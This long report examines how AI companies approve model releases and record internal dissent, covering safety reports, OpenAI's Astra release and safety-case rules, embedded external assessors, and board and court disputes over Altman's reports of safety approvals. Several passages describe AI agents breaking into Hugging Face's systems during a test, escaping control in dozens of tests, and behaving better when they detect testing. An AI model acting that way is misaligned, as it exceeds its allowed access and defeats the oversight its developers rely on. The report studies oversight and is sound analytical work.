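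For Opus 4.6, Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed. METR was less convinced by the tests of the model's behaviour, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better when they do. It thought Anthropic could have missed some milder forms of misconduct.

In both cases the reviewers could accept the conclusion while rejecting steps in the argument, and readers can see which steps they rejected. A yes-or-no vote would not have recorded this. But the reviews came too late to affect the releases. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February 2026, five days after releasing the model, and METR's review followed in March.

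Since February 2026 the regular Risk Reports have taken over much of this work. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the internal criticism it sends to the board and the LTBT, so outside reviewers remain the better source. In November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, which the staff surveys also covered. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help.

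### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided not to make it generally available. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to find and repair weaknesses in important systems before attackers found them. Anthropic still published a long system card.

Anthropic wrote in that card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. One of the clearest cases of restraint by any AI company therefore happened outside the procedure meant to produce it, so outsiders can't use the policy to work out who proposed the restriction, who opposed it or what would have been enough to lift it. When executives hold back a model that the rules would let them release, they can also change their minds without breaking any rule.

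Anthropic also held back an early version of the model for 24 hours of alignment tests before letting staff use it widely, a check it had not applied to earlier models. A day is a short time to study a new model, but it gave someone a chance to object before colleagues began relying on it. Anthropic judged the finished model to be its best aligned so far, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Well-informed employees could accept both judgements and still disagree about whether to let anyone use the model.

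### OpenAI's Astra

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking an internal cybersecurity test. They ran on unreleased models, so nobody had yet needed to approve their release. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it used for customers would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied the same monitoring to all its internal work.

OpenAI says Astra, its next major model, was not involved. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release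 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI had also paused some training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want) on the latest models intended for release, and a separate, longer hold on the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

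OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company also adopted a rule for stopping work. When the system raises its highest-priority alert, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue, rather than on objectors, who usually bear it in release decisions.

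OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and wrote that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". These are nearly the words of its Preparedness Framework, so this was the formal finding that the rules require. OpenAI gave several reasons:

- Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.
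- In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, with safeguards turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests. Astra never did.
- OpenAI would monitor Astra's reasoning and actions after release and automatically stop activity that looked unauthorised.
- Only a small group of testers would initially get help with advanced cybersecurity work.

This is good evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor in these respects, but OpenAI had to decide whether it was safe enough. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 17 attempts in 200 would get through, compared with 11 for the Larkfield tester. The comparison is rough, since Astra has other safeguards behind its refusals and the attacks are different. Still, people at OpenAI probably disagreed about whether those figures were good enough. The company was still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards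 when it announced its conclusion, and it released the model two days later, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

The three posts OpenAI published before releasing Astra don't mention the Safety Advisory Group or its recommendation, and they don't name the person who approved the release. OpenAI was more open in April 2025, when it wrote in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that the group had reviewed the test results and found that neither model reached the High threshold. It could easily have included a similar sentence about Astra. Without one, readers can't tell whether the group supported the release, asked for more tests or had not finished its review when leadership decided.

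Unlike the posts, the system card for Astra includes a useful log of changes since the release. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected figures for a set of medical questions, rewrote a section on models that reason about how their developers will grade or monitor them, and removed a chart to reduce confusion. The log makes it harder for a company to alter its case quietly, but it doesn't show whether anyone had pointed out the problems before launch.

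### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether to continue a frontier reinforcement learning run, a decision that comes long before release. OpenAI now thinks a developer should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes AI models behave in complicated, unpredictable ways.

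The procedure has four steps, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The training team explains how it will keep the run safe through alignment training, isolated computing environments and live monitoring.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for gaps in that argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent report.
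4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.

This seems to be the only procedure either company has published that requires someone to write the opposing case and someone else to answer it. Because writing the objection is somebody's job, the procedure doesn't depend on a junior employee being brave enough to object, and it leaves a record even when everyone wants to continue.

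But a dissent report may not record anyone's actual disagreement. Its writer may privately think the run is safe, and after the tenth report may be putting little thought into the argument. A colleague who does think the run is dangerous has no guaranteed place in the process. If Larkfield used this procedure for its releases, talking to the tester who had beaten the filter 11 times would make the writer's report much more useful, but the published steps would not require it.

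The vetoes are stronger than any power OpenAI gives its advisers over releases. On paper, the chief scientist alone could stop a training run, but the same person's advice against releasing the finished model would not be binding. It isn't clear whether the CEO could overrule a veto. The reviewers are also executives, and one of them may want a run to go ahead because it belongs to their own department. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI addresses this by making the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.

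Oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee should be able to read the safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to check them. If staff discover a flaw that undermines a case, such as a new security hole, they are supposed to start a plan for pausing every affected run. A run should also pause automatically when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI intends to publish its findings, and employees should be able to request transcripts of the model's actions.

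These were good-practice guidelines, not a binding policy. OpenAI was reportedly still putting them into effect and expected to change them in the following weeks. Earlier the same day, OpenAI had announced another pause in training its latest models, after more reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. No public account indicates whether a veto or a dissent report played a part in that pause.

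### Outsiders inside OpenAI

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October. They urged the company to keep Altman's promise in a letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

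OpenAI announced the first four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will look for signs that models have tried to undermine OpenAI's controls, and assess whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run to date.
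- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the people Transluce sends. Those people will see a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI staff can otherwise use, as well as transcripts from earlier training runs and safety case documents. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

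Disputes about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that does not resolve them, Transluce, the outside assessor, can take its concerns directly to the committee, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce therefore has a clearer route to the board than an OpenAI employee who disagrees with the Compliance team.

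The rules on conversations with employees are stricter. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only with staff on a list OpenAI approves. If other employees approach them, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

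These rules would protect facts better than objections. If the Larkfield tester worked at OpenAI and told Apollo about her 11 successful attacks, Apollo might be able to repeat them and publish the result. But it would struggle to confirm independently that she had asked her managers for a delay and that they had refused. Unless OpenAI confirmed this, her dissent would stay private. OpenAI has reason to worry that an assessor could mistake one employee's grievance for a fact about the company, but Apollo could address this by describing the objection as one person's view.

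The publication terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. Transluce now has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Apollo's terms add that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

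However, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The Hugging Face attack came from unreleased models, so this exception covers the kind of system that has caused the most trouble. The committee would learn of a problem with such a model, but the public would have to rely on OpenAI to disclose it.

Critics think the programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. That is a serious gap for studying dissent, because an engineer who dislikes a decision is more likely to complain to colleagues in chat than to write a formal report. Transluce itself warns that its access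 is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to staff who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz thinks the critics are right about the broken promise but is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors. Goodfire's role looks to him much like contract work for OpenAI, but he welcomes the extra help studying how models work internally.

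Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that embedded evaluation programmes "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions. Under its published terms, Transluce has a right to be heard by the committee, but OpenAI doesn't have to answer before releasing a model.

### Objections and refusals that leave no public trace

Companies write system cards for models they have decided to release. When an executive rejects a model, the company normally has nothing to publish, so outsiders rarely learn of refusals. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had persuaded the CEO to cancel three models last year, the group's public record could look the same as if it had approved every model. Mythos Preview is a partial exception because Anthropic wanted to explain why most customers couldn't have it.

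The release documents don't record votes either. Anthropic's staff surveys come closest, but respondents judged what a model could do, not whether the company should release it. Someone could have answered that Opus 4.6 was nowhere near replacing a researcher and still have opposed its release for another reason.

Some objections became public only because someone outside the company reported them. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that models could come out on time. In its three posts before Astra's release, OpenAI described at length the security improvements it made after the attack but didn't mention these warnings.

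Even the people who write the documents may have doubts that don't appear in them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) describes his essay for The Atlantic, in which he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved between launches too quickly to take proper care. The company says it is still improving how it handles safety and security.

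## Board disputes and court records

AI companies disclose little about who approved a model when they release it. Outsiders have learned more from disputes over how the companies are run, nearly all of them at OpenAI. Its board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and he returned within five days. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a rival, sued it in 2024, and several of its former leaders testified under oath. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026.

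This evidence varies in quality. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, but an honest witness may only be repeating what someone else told them. Reporters and authors can talk to more people, though readers often can't tell who those people are or what they wanted.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The earliest disputes concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that reviewed OpenAI's most capable models. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and built OpenAI's models into products such as Bing, so either company could release a new model to the public.

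Microsoft described the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in products. For each review, their staff documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. The DSB reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each product that used the model.

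Microsoft doesn't name the members of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), explain how they reached decisions or specify whether they could refuse a release. It calls the process a "review", while people who later described the disputes talk about "approval", which suggests that releases needed the DSB's consent, not just its advice. Microsoft also doesn't say whether the DSB had to report to OpenAI's directors. If it didn't, the directors had to rely on Altman and his executives to tell them what the DSB had decided.

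### Three disputes about approval

Much of the public story comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a book excerpt that drew on insiders' accounts.

| Dispute | When | Allegation | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three GPT-4 features | Winter 2022 | Altman told directors that the DSB had approved all three, but it had approved one | Book |
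| GPT-4 in India | Around the same time | Microsoft tested the model without the DSB's approval, and Altman didn't tell the directors | Book, press interview and an admission by Microsoft |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | Altman wrongly told a colleague that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the DSB | Book and sworn testimony |

In the first dispute, Altman told OpenAI's board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, asked for proof and found that the DSB had approved only one. Toner may have repeated this under oath when she later testified in Musk's lawsuit, but the detailed public account is Hagey's.

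Altman may have made an honest mistake, for instance by assuming that two pending reviews had finished. Either way, the directors learned the truth only after one of them asked for documents. Suppose Larkfield's CEO told his board that the advisory group had approved three new features. If the directors received the group's minutes directly, they could quickly catch a false claim, whether it was a mistake or a lie.

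The India test is the best established of the three disputes, although the main evidence isn't sworn testimony. According to Hagey, an employee told a director about the test in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also described it to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the DSB had not reviewed the test beforehand.

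Microsoft had a strong reason not to admit this unless it was true, but the admission covers only Microsoft's part. It doesn't show when Altman learned of the test or whether he deliberately kept it from the directors.

The GPT-4 Turbo dispute was about whether the model needed a review. Altman allegedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided it didn't. Hagey reports that Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied telling Altman this. Lawyers in Musk's case later asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth. She answered "no" under oath, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

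Murati is a good witness to what Altman told her, but a weaker one to what the lawyers had told him, since she wasn't part of that conversation and he could have misunderstood them. Sensible people could also disagree about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a second review, because it was a newer version of a model that the DSB had already reviewed.

Murati's answer also doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the DSB. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, had included the episode in a memo to directors under a heading that accused Altman of lying. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the DSB. He also realised in hindsight that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed a review.

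### What the directors knew in November 2023

OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023 and made Murati interim CEO (Fortune, 2023). It accused him of not being consistently candid with the directors. Almost all of the company's staff then threatened to leave, and Altman returned. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, stayed on the board.

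The directors complained largely about not being kept informed. Toner testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, in testimony quoted by the Daily Journal. She had given the same account in a May 2024 podcast interview, so her testimony repeated it under oath but didn't independently corroborate it.

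Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she isn't neutral, but her account fits Toner's.

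Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied to Toner in The Economist in 2024. They pointed out that OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for months. That is a fair reason to have treated the launch as routine, but it doesn't contradict Toner's claim that nobody told the directors.

Some complaints were not about safety. For example, the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund.

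### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever was a director as well as chief scientist. In 2023 he wrote a 52-page memo for D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley, the three independent directors, after one or more of them asked him for supporting screenshots. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. CTech reported from his deposition that he sent the memo by disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He also wrote a memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which Musk's lawyers still didn't have when they questioned Sutskever two years later.

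Sutskever did little to check the memo about Altman. He testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He never asked the top lawyer about the GPT-4 Turbo episode. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to several other people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested that the directors talk to some of them, but didn't know whether anyone had. Asked what he had learned since, he mentioned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

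Murati disagreed with the directors' decision to fire Altman, though her screenshots helped to justify it. She testified that he had sometimes deceived her and others, but that she wanted him to remain CEO and had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they had fired him.

NASA's Formal Dissent procedure, in which the two sides write down which facts they agree on, would have suited the GPT-4 Turbo claim very well. Altman and the lawyer could each have answered the claim in writing that autumn, and the directors could have compared their answers with the DSB's records. Sutskever had an understandable reason for secrecy, since he was accusing the man who ran the company, but the secrecy meant that nobody tested his claims before the board acted on them. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

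### The law firm's review

After Altman's return, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down. It concluded that the old board had acted within its authority in firing Altman, but that his conduct hadn't required it to. It also found that the decision didn't arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development.

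This could be reconciled with the disputes over the DSB. A director who found out that Altman had misreported a safety approval could stop trusting what he told her while still thinking GPT-4 was safe and without objecting to any particular release. But directors who can't rely on reports about safety approvals can't do much to oversee safety. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence behind the summary, so outsiders can't tell how WilmerHale dealt with the three disputes.

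In December 2023, a month after the crisis, OpenAI published its first safety framework and created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG would send its reports "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors", according to ETV Bharat. Leadership would still decide, but the directors would no longer have to rely on Altman to learn what his advisers thought. The current framework has no equivalent rule, so the directors could again have to rely on his account.

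### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

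After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) describes. The claim against Microsoft also failed.

The court therefore never decided whether Altman had misled his directors about safety approvals, as testimony alleged, and OpenAI's victory doesn't clear him of that allegation.

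The trial put former insiders on the record and let opposing lawyers question them. According to MLex, two former directors and a former safety employee testified on 7 May, and one of them described "a toxic culture of lying". *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) attributes the phrase to a former director who had voted to remove Altman. When Altman took the stand the following week, Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

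Murati and Sutskever both gave evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, but they count as one source on it because Sutskever knew only what Murati had told him. Both also had interests of their own, having founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. That gave him some reason to go easy on the company, so his criticisms are a little more believable and his doubts about his own memo are a little less so.

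Sutskever's deposition also has gaps. He often couldn't remember dates or exact words, and his lawyer told him not to answer several questions, including how much his stake in OpenAI was worth. Musk's lawsuit was about a charity's purpose, so his lawyers had more use for evidence that Altman was dishonest than for an account of how the Deployment Safety Board had tested GPT-4. Most of the testimony about approvals concerned 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI had neither the Safety Advisory Group nor a board safety committee.

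### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to advise it on important safety decisions. The first members included Altman, other directors, and five senior staff, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. So Altman was helping to supervise his own decisions, alongside people who worked for him. Within a year, three of the five staff had left the company or moved to other work.

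The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety procedures. OpenAI then made it independent of management, as announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. D'Angelo had earlier voted to remove Altman as chief executive over a lack of candour.

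OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Company leaders would brief the committee on the tests of major models. The committee had already reviewed the criteria and test results for o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve a new framework with clear criteria for launches. It isn't clear whether the 2025 Preparedness Framework was meant to be that framework, but under its rules, OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to it.

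In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the SSC part of their terms for letting OpenAI restructure its business. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, describes several of them:

- OpenAI must put safety and security ahead of financial considerations when it makes decisions about them.
- Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation but not on the board of the for-profit company it controls.
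- He can attend all of the for-profit board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions.

The SSC can also require safeguards or halt a release even when a model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds, which matters to anyone who disagrees with a judgement but can't point to a breach. A similar committee at Larkfield could hold back Larkfield 3 because it considered 11 successes in 200 attempts alarming, even if the framework set no limit.

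Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers that his committee already had, but OpenAI would find it harder to abandon a promise to two attorneys general than to rewrite its own policy. The agreements also let Kolter learn about the company's safety decisions without relying entirely on what Altman chooses to tell him.

There is no public evidence that the SSC has ever delayed or refused a release. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted one or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential. He said it could "request delays", which sounds weaker than an authority to impose them, though he may have been speaking loosely. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had restated that authority in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* without mentioning any use of it.

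Kolter's silence is consistent with the SSC approving everything, or with it often getting the changes it wants without stopping a release, because executives who know it can block one might fix problems first. OpenAI's slower release of Astra in August 2026 doesn't show which is true, since OpenAI hasn't publicly credited the SSC with that decision.

The committee may also lack the time and staff to challenge executives. Its members had other demanding jobs, and a committee that relies mainly on executives' briefings about models can miss whatever the executives leave out. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" in 2025, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. He also warned that the commitments could go unfulfilled.

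### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, the attorney general who negotiated California's terms with OpenAI, sued the company on 16 November 2026. The suit centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, which he says involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta accuses them of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

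The state's main complaint concerns decisions that OpenAI made before anyone had to approve a release. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that the company "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models" without adequate safeguards.

The complaint bears on release decisions because it alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but had made only 27 of them public. If that is accurate, OpenAI's public documents gave readers a badly incomplete picture. However, the two totals might use different definitions of an incident, and the court hasn't tested either of them.

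OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack.

Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Fifty violations by each of the two defendants would cost $250,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted every misled customer separately. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged practices. For future models, the most important remedy would probably be a court order changing how OpenAI works, which could specify who must approve a risky test.

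The case could also expose records of dissent. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. To prove that, his lawyers will want to know who warned OpenAI, when, and what executives replied. Two employees reportedly emailed top executives about security months before the attack. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other, the state could ask for:

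- those emails and the replies to them
- the SAG's reports and recommendations
- the SSC's minutes from before July
- the full list of incidents, with the names of the people who decided which to disclose
- sworn testimony from the people who approved the tests

OpenAI could resist some of these requests. It can withhold its lawyers' confidential advice, which could matter a lot if executives asked the legal department whether a test needed approval. It can also ask the judge to keep documents secret. If the two sides settle early, much of the evidence may never become public. Musk's case took well over a year to reach trial, so testimony about the Hugging Face attack could also take a long time.

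The suit may also lead OpenAI's lawyers to discourage frank emails. But if an executive had given the two employees specific reasons why the existing security was adequate, that reply would now be some of the company's best evidence.

### Why other companies may only look calmer

OpenAI's disputes became public only through an unusual run of events. Its nonprofit board could fire the chief executive and was willing to do so. An estranged co-founder was rich enough to take a failing case to trial. The company also needed the cooperation of two attorneys general because it wanted to restructure a charity.

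Other developers have had nothing comparable. The published frameworks of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI don't give their boards a vote on individual releases, so if an executive there misreported a safety approval, it might be to another executive, with no director present. Microsoft itself received little scrutiny over India until a former OpenAI employee spoke to a newspaper.

Even at OpenAI, the facts came out slowly. Altman's statement about the three GPT-4 features dates from winter 2022, Hagey's excerpt appeared in March 2025, and jurors heard Murati's testimony in May 2026. A similar dispute at another company in 2024 could easily still be secret. If three companies each had one serious dispute that year, and each dispute had an independent one in five chance of becoming public by now, there would be about a 51% chance that outsiders had heard of none of them.

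OpenAI may have behaved worse than its competitors. Several people who worked closely with Altman have testified that he was not always truthful with them, and no comparable group has testified about the head of another AI company. But nobody has questioned the other companies' former directors and executives under oath about release decisions, so the lack of testimony is weak evidence that those companies behaved better.

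The written rules are a safer basis for comparison. Anthropic's executives must send the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the internal criticism of each Risk Report, so its directors should depend less on the CEO's word than OpenAI's did in 2022. Outsiders can't currently check whether the executives pass on all of that criticism.

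## Accounts from employees and leaked documents

Employee accounts and leaked documents sometimes show what happened to an objection even when there has been no lawsuit. They are the best available evidence on releases at Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, whose former leaders have not had to testify about those releases. An employee's account of her own meeting is more reliable than an unnamed source's account of someone else's, and an email from the time is usually more reliable than either. It also matters whether a company denies the facts or only disputes what they mean.

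### Google's review of Bard

In March 2023 two Google employees who reviewed AI products for risk tried to stop the launch of Bard, the company's rival to ChatGPT. The New York Times reported a few weeks later that they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, removed their recommendation from the review and played down the risks. Google released Bard on 21 March and called it an experiment.

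Gennai told the Times that the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether Google should go ahead, because Bard was only an experiment. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the review and added further risks. Bloomberg reported that she then passed the review to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch.

The edit is well established, although the sources were unnamed and Google has not published either version. People still dispute whether Gennai weakened or improved the review. Her view of the reviewers' job is defensible, since a company can ask one group for evidence and another for a decision. But the senior leaders may have read a list of risks without learning that the people who compiled it wanted to stop the launch. Similarly, written advice never reached the people who decided to launch Challenger.

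### A Microsoft engineer who kept escalating

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator in his spare time. In December 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind it. Microsoft told him to report the problem to OpenAI. When he heard nothing back, he published an open letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down, and he did.

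He then wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state in January 2024, and to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in March. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, because the tool produced violent and sexualised images even from harmless requests. Failing that, he wanted the company to stop presenting the app as suitable for everyone.

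Jones's account is first-hand, and because he published his letters, outsiders can follow almost every step. Microsoft said the technique he had reported did not get past the safeguards in its products, and it pointed to its internal reporting channels. Within days of the March letters, which Jones wrote while still working at Microsoft, CNBC found that the company had begun blocking some of the prompts he had complained about. He seems to have won a partial fix, though Microsoft may have been planning it anyway.

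### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The Washington Post reported two months later that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one unnamed source said. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff. A member of its Preparedness team confirmed the tight schedule but said the team had finished the tests.

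The article's sources are unnamed, but both sides accept that the team had very little time, so the schedule is fairly well established. The article is good evidence that OpenAI put pressure on its testers, but nobody in it describes formally recommending a delay, so it provides no evidence of an override.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in the same week as the launch. He had co-led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The Next Web quotes his complaint that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike knew the company's priorities first-hand, but he didn't name a release he thought OpenAI should have stopped.

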